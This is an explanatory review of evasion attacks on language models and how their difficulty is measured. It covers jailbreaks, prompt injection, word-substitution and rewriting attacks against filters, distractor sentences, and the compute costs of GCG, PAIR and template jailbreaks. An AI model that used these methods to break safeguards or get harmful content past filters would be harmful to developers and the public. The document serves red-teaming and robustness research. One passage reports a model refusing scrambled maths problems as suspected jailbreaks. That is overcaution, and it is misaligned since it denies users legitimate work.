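# Evasion attacks on large language models and what makes a model hard to attack

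## What an evasion attack is and what makes one hard

An evasion attack is an input designed to make a trained model give an output it should not. The attacker changes only the input, not the model. The target may be a spam filter, a malware scanner, a program that labels photographs, or a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Researchers and developers commonly say that the difficulty of such an attack depends on the model's adversarial robustness, meaning how well the model keeps to its intended behaviour on inputs that an attacker chooses. This claim can be a useful prediction or an empty statement, depending on how the two are measured. People measure difficulty in words changed, computation, attempts, hours of expert work or dollars, and they measure robustness in several ways too.

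### How a language model answers, and how it learns to refuse

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step, often a few hundred times for a single answer. The choice is usually partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random. The same question can therefore get different answers, which an attacker can exploit by asking again.

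*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference work on such attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how developers usually train a language model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of internet text. The developer then fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of examples of good answers. Next, people compare answers, a second model learns from these comparisons to predict which answer people prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. The model learns to refuse in these later stages, from examples and comparisons in which the better reply to a harmful request is to decline.

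Safety training makes a refusal the likely continuation of a harmful request, at least when the request resembles those in the training data, but it does not reliably delete what the model learned in pre-training. Vassilev and colleagues give two general reasons why safety training can fail. A request may be of a kind that the model can handle but safety training did not cover, or it may bring the model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse. Developers therefore add other safeguards, such as classifiers (separate models that flag harmful inputs or answers) and account monitoring.

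### Evasion and its neighbours

Evasion targets a finished model, whereas poisoning tampers with the training data or the training process before the model is finished. For instance, a poisoner might buy web domains that a public training set links to and replace the pages. Model extraction, or stealing the model, works through queries to a finished model, as evasion often does, but the thief wants the model's parameters or architecture rather than any particular answer. An attacker who can alter the parameters doesn't need crafted inputs. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and further training can remove its refusals, which NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention.

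The categories partly overlap. Someone who steals a model can use it to design better evasion attacks, and a backdoor attack needs both poisoned training data and, later, a trigger in the input. How hard a model is to evade is also only one part of how hard it is to misuse. A model could resist crafted inputs very well, yet anyone willing to retrain it could still remove its refusals.

### From malware scanners to chatbots

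Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and Lowd and Meek, showed that crafted messages could get past simple spam filters. The modern form dates from 2013. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files. It is a conference paper from 2013 that went online in 2017.

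Those detectors counted keywords in a file's internal structure and turned the counts into a score g(x), positive for a malicious file and negative for a legitimate one. The attacker starts with a malicious file x₀ and looks for an altered file x with the lowest possible score, subject to a limit on the alteration:

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ B.

Here d is a distance between the two files and B is the most the attacker may change. Biggio and colleagues chose d to reflect the attacker's effort, so the definition accounted for an attack's difficulty from the start. Objects are easy to add to a PDF but hard to remove without corrupting the file, so they measured distance by the number of keywords added. They found good additions by following the gradient, or slope, of the score, which shows the change that lowers it fastest.

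The detectors were trained and tested on 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, and set to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of the harmless ones. Adding five to ten keywords to a malicious file almost always got it past a linear support vector machine, a standard simple classifier. An attacker who could not see inside the detector did nearly as well by training a copy on just 100 files, labelled with the detector's verdicts, and attacking the copy.

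Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in the deep networks that had recently transformed image recognition, and coined the term "adversarial examples". They put the problem the other way round. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network answer l:

minimise ‖r‖, subject to f(x + r) = l,

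with x + r still a valid image. For every network and every sample they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. On images of handwritten digits they compared these changes with random noise. Noise about sixteen times as strong left the digits barely legible, and the network still read about half of them correctly. With the small, chosen changes it read none. The same network was thus hard to fool for someone adding noise and easy for someone who could compute a gradient.

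Changes computed against one digit classifier also misled others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) gives Biggio and colleagues priority for the gradient method, while Vassilev and colleagues treat the two papers as independent discoveries of the same year. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) then attributed the weakness to the largely linear way in which networks respond to their inputs. They derived a method that needs only one gradient step and used its output as extra training data, a defence called adversarial training. The single-step method made both the attack and the defence fast enough for routine use.

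Text was harder to attack than images. An attacker can brighten a pixel by half a percent, but has to swap a word for a different one, which may alter the meaning. Researchers got around this by using gradients to choose among possible substitutions. After 2020, they used the same kind of search on chatbots to look for strings that make a model begin its reply by agreeing to the request.

Chatbots also changed how to measure the effort an attack takes. Somebody altering a photograph has to keep it looking like the same photograph, so the size of the change is a sensible measure. A chatbot user who wants forbidden instructions has no such limit and may write ten pages of anything. The number of altered words is therefore a poor measure of that person's effort, which goes into repeated attempts, computing time, or days spent working out what to write.

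### Three things an attacker may want

The oldest aim of an evasion attack is to make a model give a wrong answer. For example, a malware scanner passes malware, or a model that sorts product reviews labels an angry review as happy. NIST classifies this as an integrity violation, and its taxonomy uses the word "evasion" only for such attacks on predictive AI, meaning systems that assign labels or numbers. It uses other names for attacks at the same stage on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images.

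A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. NIST's glossary defines it as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", where "direct" means that the attacker is the system's own user. Some jailbreaks work for only one request. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, which makes it far more useful to a malicious user, who can reuse it for new questions instead of finding another jailbreak each time.

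The remaining aim is to hijack a task. Language models receive their instructions and the material they read in one stream of text, so a stranger who plants instructions in a web page, email or document can sometimes divert a model that reads it on a user's behalf. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection. The user is usually the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. NIST also uses the term direct prompt injection, for cases where the user overrides the instructions of whoever built the application.

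*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) makes a similar distinction between jailbreaking, which breaks a safety policy, and prompt injection, which gets a system to treat an attacker's content as instructions. One attack can do both. The survey also uses "evasion" for inputs that get past the classifiers guarding a chatbot, which is close to the term's original meaning. Although NIST does not use the term for all three aims, it is reasonable to do so because each involves an adversary who controls some of the input to a finished model with fixed parameters. NIST's own definition of an adversarial example is compatible with this broader use, since it covers "misbehavior" as well as misclassification.

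Attackers face different constraints depending on their aims. A spammer's altered message must still sell something. An attacker who injects an instruction may have to write it in advance, without knowing what the user will ask or seeing how the model responds. A jailbreaker can read each reply and try again.

### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, or full knowledge of the system, and can compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. NIST places gray-box cases in between, such as when the attacker knows a model's architecture but not its parameters.

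Black-box services differ in how much they return. Some give the model's confidence along with its answer, and an attacker can use small changes in that number to estimate the gradient. Others return only the final answer, so the attacker has to search for the inputs at which it changes. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent attacks of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against image classifiers. An attacker can also build or download a substitute model, as Biggio and colleagues did with their 100 files, and attack that instead, hoping that the same attack will work on the target.

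Testers often assume white-box access even where no real attacker would have it, because a defence that withstands the worst case should withstand milder ones. Greater access cannot make an attack harder, since an attacker who has the weights can still ignore them and use only prompts. For the same reason, adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs or adjusts against the particular defence, are a better test than static attacks, which are fixed in advance.

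### From success rates to difficulty

Most studies report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks, or of targeted requests, that succeed within a stated attack budget (a limit on the resources a tester may use). Testers measure it by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that two such rates may have little in common. In jailbreak studies, the rate is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, although its name suggests a share of attacks. Studies also differ in how many attempts they allow for each request.

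Their main example is a paper by Huang and colleagues that reported 89% success for its new method and 31% for an established rival against the same Llama 2 model from Meta. The rival got one answer per request. The new method drew 392 answers per request, across 49 settings of the software, and submitted the one that looked most harmful. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

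1 − (1 − p)^K,

and with p at only 1% and K at 392 this comes to 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent a smaller Llama 2 model plain, undisguised requests, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got a harmful answer at least once for 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges to decide what counted as harmful, so the numbers do not line up exactly, but most of the apparent power of a clever method may come from asking often.

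Even the success rate for a single try can mislead, because it doesn't show how much repeated tries would help an attacker. Suppose a model complies with 20% of harmful requests when asked once. It might always comply with one request in five and never with the others, or it might comply with every request one time in five. With ten tries per request, an attacker would succeed on 20% of requests to the first kind of model and 89% of requests to the second. Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising the temperature left the one-try rate at about 20% over most of the range. But it moved many requests from practically no chance of success to a small one, which makes repeated tries more likely to succeed on them.

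Errors by the judge can also distort measured failure rates. In a worked example, two systems each fail half the time and the judge correctly labels 80% of each system's answers, yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. Some test requests are not harmful to begin with, so getting a model to comply with them doesn't measure its robustness. Chouldechova and colleagues found that in one published set, only one of ten requests about political activities would clearly break the policy in question if the model complied.

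Attack difficulty turns the success rate round. A success rate fixes the budget and asks how often attacks succeed, which is how Biggio and colleagues framed their problem. Difficulty fixes the chance of success and asks for the price, as Szegedy and colleagues did. Take a model M, a set A of all the attacks open to someone with a given level of access, a unit of cost, and a target probability t:

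difficulty(M, A, t) = the smallest c such that some attack in A, spending at most c, succeeds against M with probability at least t.

How hard a model is to attack depends on the easiest attack that works, which is the one real attackers use. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images without optimising anything. Any successful test therefore sets an upper bound on the difficulty, equal to the effort the tester used. Only a proof can set a lower bound, because even after a test fails, there may be an easier attack that nobody has tried.

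Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) use a version of this in *Risk Under Pressure*, with computation as the unit. For each attack, they record the least average computation at which it succeeds on a share τ of the requests, usually half. A recorded value of infinity means only that the attack did not reach that share within ten queries.

The paper illustrates the need for the measure with two imaginary models, each asked for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies at once. The other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. If an attack counts as successful when any of ten tries works, the success rate is 100% against both models, although the second takes ten times as many tries to break. That difference may not matter to a lone user with a free afternoon, but it matters a lot to someone who wants ten thousand such articles or who risks losing an account with every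 refused request.

Classical computer security has long called this quantity the work factor, a term that Ehghaghi and colleagues take from cryptography textbooks of the 1990s. A system's work factor is the computational effort an adversary needs to break it, assuming the adversary knows the design. A lock or a cipher does not have to be unbreakable if breaking it takes more effort than what it protects is worth, and they argue that developers of language models should aim for the same standard.

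The analogy with ciphers is helpful up to a point. A cipher's designer can calculate how much work it would take to try every key, and each extra bit of key length doubles that work. A better attack may need less work, but the calculation gives a starting point. A language model has no keys, so its designer can't make the same calculation. Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable security proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, so in practice a model's work factor is the effort required by the best attack found so far, and it can drop suddenly when someone finds a better one.

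The units cannot always be converted into one another either. The rate for converting computation into electricity or dollars depends on the hardware, and there is no fixed rate between a week of an expert's time and a million automatic queries. Finding a method also takes a different amount of effort from using it. If a universal jailbreak takes a month to find and a minute to apply, the first harmful answer takes far more effort than each later one.

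### When the principle is true by definition

If difficulty means the computation an attack requires, it is circular to explain it by a robustness that is defined the same way. Ehghaghi and colleagues treat a model as more robust when breaking it takes more computation. That is a sensible convention, but under it robustness cannot explain why a model takes more computation to break. The claim that robust models take more computation to attack becomes true by definition, so no experiment could contradict it.

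The claim that more robust models are harder to attack can be tested if robustness and difficulty are measured separately. Researchers could score the robustness of several models in one way, such as by how often a fixed set of attacks succeeds against each. They could then have someone attack the same models by another method, with different access, or with effort measured in another unit, and check whether the models with higher scores take more effort to break. If the ranking mostly holds, robustness is a real property of a model, and a buyer or regulator can rely on a single good test of it. Otherwise, a model only has separate levels of resistance to different attacks, and its score on one benchmark is a poor guide to how much effort the next attacker will need.

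In the paper by Biggio and colleagues, how robust a detector looked depended on the attack used to test it. Under a plain gradient attack, neural networks looked much more robust than support vector machines, because the network's score was almost flat over large regions and the search stalled after a few steps without a gradient to follow. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that made the altered file more like legitimate ones. This got the search moving again and made the networks much easier to evade, though it made the attack on the linear support vector machine less efficient. The detectors themselves had not changed, so a buyer who chose the neural network because of the first test would have been misled by a weakness in the attack. Vassilev and colleagues report that the same pattern has since appeared across the field, with new defences often looking very strong and then quickly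 failing against attacks their designers did not foresee. For language models, Ehghaghi and colleagues find that resistance to one kind of jailbreak can be a bad predictor of resistance to another.

The principle could also fail because how hard it is to attack a deployed chatbot may depend mostly on things outside the model, such as the filters in front of it, how quickly the company closes suspicious accounts, whether the weights are public, and how much the attacker already knows. Two services running the same model could then differ widely in how hard they are to attack. One could defend the principle by counting these factors as part of the system's robustness, but that would make it circular again.

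## Small changes that produce wrong answers

The oldest evasion attacks on language models alter a text so slightly that a person reads it the same way, but the model's answer changes. A character attack might drop a letter, swap two neighbouring letters or put an "l" where an "i" belongs. People read past such typos, but a misspelt word splits into different tokens, so the model receives an unfamiliar input. William Hackett and colleagues reported in 2025 that changes like these can get harmful prompts past some commercial filters. A word attack swaps in a near-synonym, such as "jovial" for "happy". A sentence attack can paraphrase the text, or leave it alone and add a sentence unrelated to the question.

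### How a search finds the words that matter

If each word in a twenty-word review has thirty possible substitutes, there are about 10³⁰ versions of the review, far too many to try. Attackers therefore look first for the words on which the model's decision depends most. A typical search deletes or masks one word at a time and records how far the model's confidence in its original label falls:

importance(wᵢ) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without wᵢ).

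Here x is the text, y is the original label and wᵢ is the word in position i. Deleting "tremendous" from a glowing review may lower the model's confidence in y a lot, while deleting "the" hardly changes it. The search then takes the most important word, tries its substitutes, keeps the one that lowers the confidence most, and repeats this with the next most important word until the label flips. Ranking takes one query per word and testing takes one query per substitute, so changing three words in this example takes about 20 + 3 × 30 = 110 queries. Because the search never revisits earlier choices, it can miss a smaller change that would also have worked.

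Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024), in *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, measured these costs on five models fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative. The models date from 2018 and 2019 and are tiny by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest. BERTAttack uses a copy of BERT, one of the five models, to suggest replacement words. ChecklistAttack draws replacements from a fixed list, and TypoAttack changes single characters. Each cell below gives the share of reviews the model got wrong, the average number of words changed and the average number of queries.

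| Model | BERTAttack | ChecklistAttack | TypoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 100%; 3.1 words; 135 queries | 40%; 1.1 words; 2 queries | 50%; 1.6 words; 381 queries |
| RoBERTa | 80%; 3.1 words; 105 queries | 20%; 1.2 words; 2 queries | 50%; 1.8 words; 357 queries |
| DistilBERT | 100%; 3.1 words; 105 queries | 30%; 1.1 words; 2 queries | 50%; 1.6 words; 355 queries |
| ALBERT | 90%; 2.5 words; 99 queries | 10%; 1.1 words; 2 queries | 80%; 1.7 words; 339 queries |
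| XLNet | 100%; 2.4 words; 85 queries | 10%; 1.1 words; 2 queries | 90%; 1.6 words; 363 queries |

TypoAttack changed about half as many words as BERTAttack but needed roughly three times as many queries, probably because a sentence offers so many possible typos. Against a deployed service, the number of queries may matter more than the number of changed words, since the operator can monitor queries. Vitorino and colleagues suggest blocking users who send long runs of nearly identical texts, which would stop an attacker who needs 350 tries but not one who needs two.

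The table also suggests that a model's robustness depends on the type of attack. XLNet was the easiest model to fool with typos but tied with ALBERT as the hardest to fool with the checklist. BERT was the easiest to fool with the checklist and among the hardest to fool with typos. The paper gives no sample size and all its success rates are multiples of ten, so small gaps mean little, but XLNet and BERT differ by 40 points on one attack and 30 on the other.

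The number of changed words is not a much better guide to how hard a model is to attack. BERTAttack failed most often against RoBERTa, where it also had to change slightly more words than against any other model. But it changed almost as many words against BERT and DistilBERT and succeeded every time.

### Whether the meaning is really the same

One review in the study praised a film whose story offered "ample opportunity for large-scale action and suspense", which the director supplied "with tremendous skill". The model labelled it positive with 100% confidence. The attack replaced "opportunity" with "need", "suspense" with "screenplay" and "tremendous" with "most", and the model then labelled the review negative with 80% confidence.

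The model may not have made a mistake. The sentence still ends with praise, in broken English, but a story with "ample need" for action sounds like it lacks action. Some readers would call the new review mixed. If they are right, the attack partly changed the review's meaning, and the model was right to respond to that change.

With images, a tight limit on the change to each pixel keeps the picture looking the same to a person, so the original label stays correct. Text has no equivalent limit, because the number of changed words doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed or determine whether the original label still applies. Changing "tremendous skill" to "little skill" replaces one word and turns praise into criticism. A careful paraphrase can replace nearly every word and still express the same judgment.

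Researchers usually resort to a numerical proxy for meaning. *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* (2025), for example, requires the similarity S(t, t′) between the original text t and the altered text t′ to stay above a threshold σ. It computes S from BERT's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. These numbers largely reflect the contexts in which words appear. Because "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts, two sentences with opposite meanings can receive a high similarity score.

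The choice of threshold affects the model's robustness score. A strict threshold excludes many fair rewrites and makes the model look robust, while a loose one counts reasonable responses to a changed text as errors. If an attack succeeds on a share s of the texts but the original answer is still right for only a share v of those successes, the real success rate is s × v. To measure v, people have to read the altered texts, and few studies have them read more than a sample.

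### Rewriting by a second language model

The search for important words needs the model's confidence, which chatbot services often don't return. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, avoided this need by using language models to rewrite the text. Their simpler attack, Static Deceptor (StaDec), uses a language model that rewrites a text and is then told whether the target still labels it correctly and whether it passes a similarity check. The model can use this feedback to revise the text for up to eight more rounds. Dynamic Deceptor (DyDec) adds one model that explains the target's decision and another that turns the explanation into new instructions for the rewriter.

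The targets were GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, both from 2024, used as content filters. Among texts that GPT-4o had first labelled correctly, DyDec succeeded on about half of the spam, 65% of the false news statements, 75% of the toxic comments and 97% of the hate speech. An older attack that relies on typos, synonyms and unguided paraphrasing never had a success rate above 1.2% on either model. A test with the older attack alone would have made GPT-4o look almost immune to small changes.

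On GPT-4o, DyDec cost an average of 7 cents per text and StaDec 1.5 cents. On a set of spam text messages, DyDec succeeded 52% of the time and StaDec 25%, so each success cost roughly 14 cents with DyDec and 6 cents with StaDec. StaDec was therefore the cheaper way to get a message through, at least for a spammer with plenty of messages to try. When Sultana and colleagues gave DyDec's successful texts to other classifiers that had played no part in the attack, between 68% and 100% of the texts worked again.

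These rates are probably too high because the rewrites often softened the original. On inspection, the hateful and toxic comments had become less aggressive, and it is correct for a filter to pass a comment that is no longer toxic. Spam had often lost its links and phone numbers. A spammer could put the missing link back, but the filter might then catch the message. StaDec's rewrites for Llama 3 were sometimes only short fragments, which the similarity check, also run by Llama 3, still accepted.

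### Irrelevant sentences

Adding a sentence avoids some of these problems because the original question stays intact. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for additions that would mislead reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Attacking such models directly is slow and expensive, so the researchers tested the additions on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3. They used GPT-4o to generate additions to 1,618 maths questions that V3 had answered correctly, with up to 20 attempts per question. V3 got 574 of the altered questions wrong, and 114 of those also misled the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, a transfer rate of 20%.

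People then checked the altered questions that had seemed to work on R1. Only 60% still meant the same as the original, and R1 answered about 80% of those incorrectly. Applying these shares to all 114 altered questions leaves about 55 real successes and lowers the transfer rate to around 10%.

From the successful attacks, Rajeev and colleagues picked three sentences that can follow any question. They are advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer could be around 175. They tried all three on 225 new problems. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and the error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs rose from about 2.8% to 8%.

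This tripling is weaker evidence than it seems, because a problem counted as a failure if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. If the baseline is the error rate for a single try, three independent tries at the unaltered question would produce at least one wrong answer 4.4% of the time for R1 (1 − 0.985³) and about 8% of the time for the smaller model. The extra tries could therefore account for nearly all of the increase. The results for single sentences are better evidence. The savings advice multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7 and the suggested answer doubled it, but the cat sentence left it unchanged, although according to the abstract that sentence more than doubles the chance of an error.

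R1 correctly answered 61 to one geometry question, using 2,346 tokens. With the suggested answer added, it used 16,420 tokens and answered 175. Over the whole test, the added sentences at least doubled the length of R1's response in 16% of cases, which raises the cost of running the model even when the answer is right.

Added sentences may distract a model because of the numbers in them. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compared the effects of adding several kinds of sentence to school maths problems. Sentences without digits did not measurably reduce accuracy. Sentences that contained a number but had no bearing on the calculation lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points, and those that read like a natural part of the problem lowered it by about 10. R1's results fit this pattern, since the cat sentence is the only one of the three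 without a number.

Tests on newer models in 2026 used other distractions, and the results varied widely. *QMFOL* (2026) added up to 20 irrelevant rules to logic puzzles. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 98.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 85.9% to 76.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 lost less than 2 points when set to reason at length and 13 points with reasoning switched off.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, found much more damage. Each of 38 models answered 60 graduate-level economics problems, five times with and five times without a passage that looked relevant but was not needed. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason by default lost 11 points and those without a reasoning mode lost 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two papers' results do not necessarily conflict, because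 *QMFOL* compared one model with itself on puzzles it could nearly always solve, while Akimitsu compared different models on much harder problems.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*. They scrambled competition maths problems in 13 ways, for instance by reversing the letters of each word, and in nearly every case told the model how to undo the change. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 53% for open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters flagged the scrambled text as a jailbreak attempt. If so, most of its drop came from a precaution against jailbreaks rather than from mistakes in the maths.

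How robust a model looks also depends on how the loss in accuracy is calculated. In *QMFOL*, the distracting rules more than tripled Gemini's error rate, from 0.35% to 1.22%, but raised that of GPT-5.4 without reasoning by less than half. Gemini therefore looks far more robust than GPT-5.4 in points of accuracy, but far less robust by growth in errors, the measure used in the study of R1. Akimitsu's average understates the effect of distractions because it includes problems that a model never solves, on which it cannot do worse. Leaving out the cases that a model solved less than half the time raises the average loss from about 12 points to 21.

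Developers can train models to ignore some distractions. Yang, Huang and colleagues found in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that training on problems with strong distractors improved performance, including on kinds of problems that were not in the training data.

### Robustness from one version to the next

Newer versions of a model do not always resist small changes better. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Over Time*, a study since extended to later models, gave the same altered texts to successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen. They measured the relative loss of accuracy,

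drop = (accuracy on clean inputs − accuracy on altered inputs) / accuracy on clean inputs.

The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did worst of the three versions of that model. On a test of film reviews, altered instructions cut its accuracy from 18.9% to 3.8%, a relative drop of 80%, while the versions before and after it lost around 40%. Its accuracy before the change was already far below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. The model often ignored the required answer format, so its score partly reflects how badly it followed instructions in general.

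The same version refused jailbreak attempts more often than the other two. Liu and colleagues suggest that new safety systems may have improved its refusals but made it worse at other tasks, though OpenAI did not publish enough detail to check this. The latest of three GPT-4o versions also resisted jailbreaks better overall but was no better at labelling altered texts. Larger Llama models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones. The labelling tests used the same altered texts for every version, taken from attacks on other models. The scores therefore measure how well old attacks carry over to a new version, and an attacker who searched for weaknesses in that version directly might need fewer changes.

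## Counting the computation needed to break ten open models

The number of changed words is a poor measure of a jailbreaker's effort, so Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation an attack requires. For a June 2026 paper, they ran jailbreaks on ten open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

Their unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication, and a TFLOP is a trillion of these. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token, so processing L tokens costs about

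C = 2NL.

A 7-billion-parameter model needs 1.4 TFLOPs to process 100 tokens, a step called a forward pass. The backward pass, which computes gradients, needs about twice as many. Unlike running time, the FLOP count does not depend on the hardware.

### The attacks and what each one computes

The simplest attack wraps the request in ready-made text. Ehghaghi and colleagues used eight published templates, including role-play personas, encodings and demands about the form of the answer. Their program picked one at random for each query. The cost is one answer from the target model plus one check by a judge, a second model that decides whether the answer is harmful:

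cost per query = 2 × N(target) × L(answer) + 2 × N(judge) × L(judge's input).

In the second attack, one language model rewrites the request for another. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, called this method PAIR. An attacker model proposes a prompt, the target answers it and a judge scores the answer. If the attempt fails, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the score, and writes a new version. Chao and colleagues ran 30 exchanges in parallel with up to three rounds each, for at most 90 queries per request. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna, an early open chatbot, with an average of 10 queries per success, and on 48% of requests to GPT-4, with an average of 24. It succeeded on 4% for Llama 2 and on none for Claude 2. Ehghaghi and colleagues used a smaller version, a single exchange of up to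 ten queries, and included the computation needed to run the attacker model.

Templates and PAIR need only black-box access, but Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) needs the model's weights. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG adds a suffix to the request, usually a string of nonsense, and searches for the suffix most likely to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. If x is the request with its suffix and y₁ … y_H are the tokens of an agreeable opening, the search minimises

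loss(x) = −log p(y₁ … y_H | x).

A model that has begun by agreeing tends to go on and answer.

Because an attacker can only replace a token, not alter it slightly, the gradient gives just a rough estimate of what each replacement would do. GCG uses these estimates to shortlist 256 replacements for each position in the suffix. It then draws a random sample of replacements from the shortlists, runs the model on each one and keeps the best. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested 128 candidates per step and counted the gradient calculation as three forward passes, so

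cost per step = (128 + 3) × 2NL + cost of one answer + cost of the judge,

where L is the length of the request and suffix together. For a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 tokens, the search alone costs 131 × 1.4 = 183 TFLOPs per step. Writing a 250-token answer costs 3.5.

The gap between attacks depends greatly on whether one counts queries or computation. Chao and colleagues counted about 256,000 queries per request for GCG on Vicuna, some 25,000 times as many as PAIR needed. In the newer test, GCG used only about ten times as much computation as PAIR to reach the same success rate on a 7-billion-parameter model. Much of the difference between these ratios comes from how many candidates GCG was allowed to try. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps with 512 candidates each, while Ehghaghi and colleagues ran at most ten steps with 128 each, and so tried at most 1/200 as many.

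### From queries to a cost curve

In the newer test, each attack on a request continued until the judge found a harmful answer or the queries ran out. For a budget of λ queries and n trials, the risk is

R(λ) = (number of trials that succeed within λ queries) / n,

and the average computation is

C(λ) = (1/n) × Σᵢ (cost of trial i up to its first success, or up to query λ if it has not succeeded).

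The risk-compute curve plots R against C as λ grows to ten. To compare models, Ehghaghi and colleagues mainly use the point at which the curve reaches 50% risk:

C@0.5 = the smallest C(λ) for which R(λ) ≥ 0.5.

This average includes the failed trials, so at exactly 50% risk each harmful answer costs twice C@0.5.

They also report average efficiency, which reflects the whole curve:

AE = (area under the risk-compute curve) / C_max,

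where C_max is the average computation at the full budget. The printed formula gives an average risk without a unit, but the published values are in risk per TFLOP, which requires dividing by computation once more. Average efficiency can separate attacks that never reach 50%. Against one version of the Tulu 3 model, neither GCG nor PAIR got that far, but PAIR was seven times as efficient.

The main test used 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, with ten random seeds for each combination of model and attack. Each cell in the table below gives the TFLOPs needed to reach 50% risk, followed by the success rate within ten queries. The tenth model, Qwen3-8B, appears only in a separate test of borrowed attacks.

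| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 59.3; 100% | 11.2; 100% | 9.2; 100% |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT | never; 31% | never; 42% | 52.4; 50% |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 521.2; 52% | 79.9; 75% | 40.9; 67% |
| Tulu 3 8B, RLVR | 503.6; 54% | 72.4; 79% | 25.7; 90% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0; 99% | 15.5; 99% | 8.2; 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7; 81% | 33.9; 97% | 13.4; 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7; 73% | 38.9; 97% | 22.8; 94% |
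| Qwen3-4B | never; 36% | 31.3; 98% | 21.2; 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0; 67% | 44.8; 75% | 24.5; 83% |

Even the attacks that use the most computation take little time in practice. A GCG run over all 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card, or one to three minutes per request. Templates and PAIR took 9 to 18 seconds per request.

### Larger models

The computation needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model well against attacks that need a lot of computation but poorly against those that need little.

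The 20-fold rise partly comes from measuring attack effort in computation. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each forward pass takes about 15 times as much computation, even if the model is no better at refusing. Its owner also pays about 15 times as much to run it.

The figure for templates has a different problem. The smallest model uses about 0.25 TFLOPs to write an answer of typical length, so nearly all of the 8.2 TFLOPs in the table must come from the judge. The judge uses about the same amount of computation per answer whatever the target, which keeps the ratio between large and small models low. Attackers who read the answers themselves would need roughly 25 times as much computation to use templates on the large models as on the small ones, again mostly because bigger models take more computation to run.

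The success rates are better evidence that size helps against some attacks more than others. GCG's success rate within ten queries fell from 99% on the smallest model to 73% on the largest, while the templates' rate fell only from 99% to 94%.

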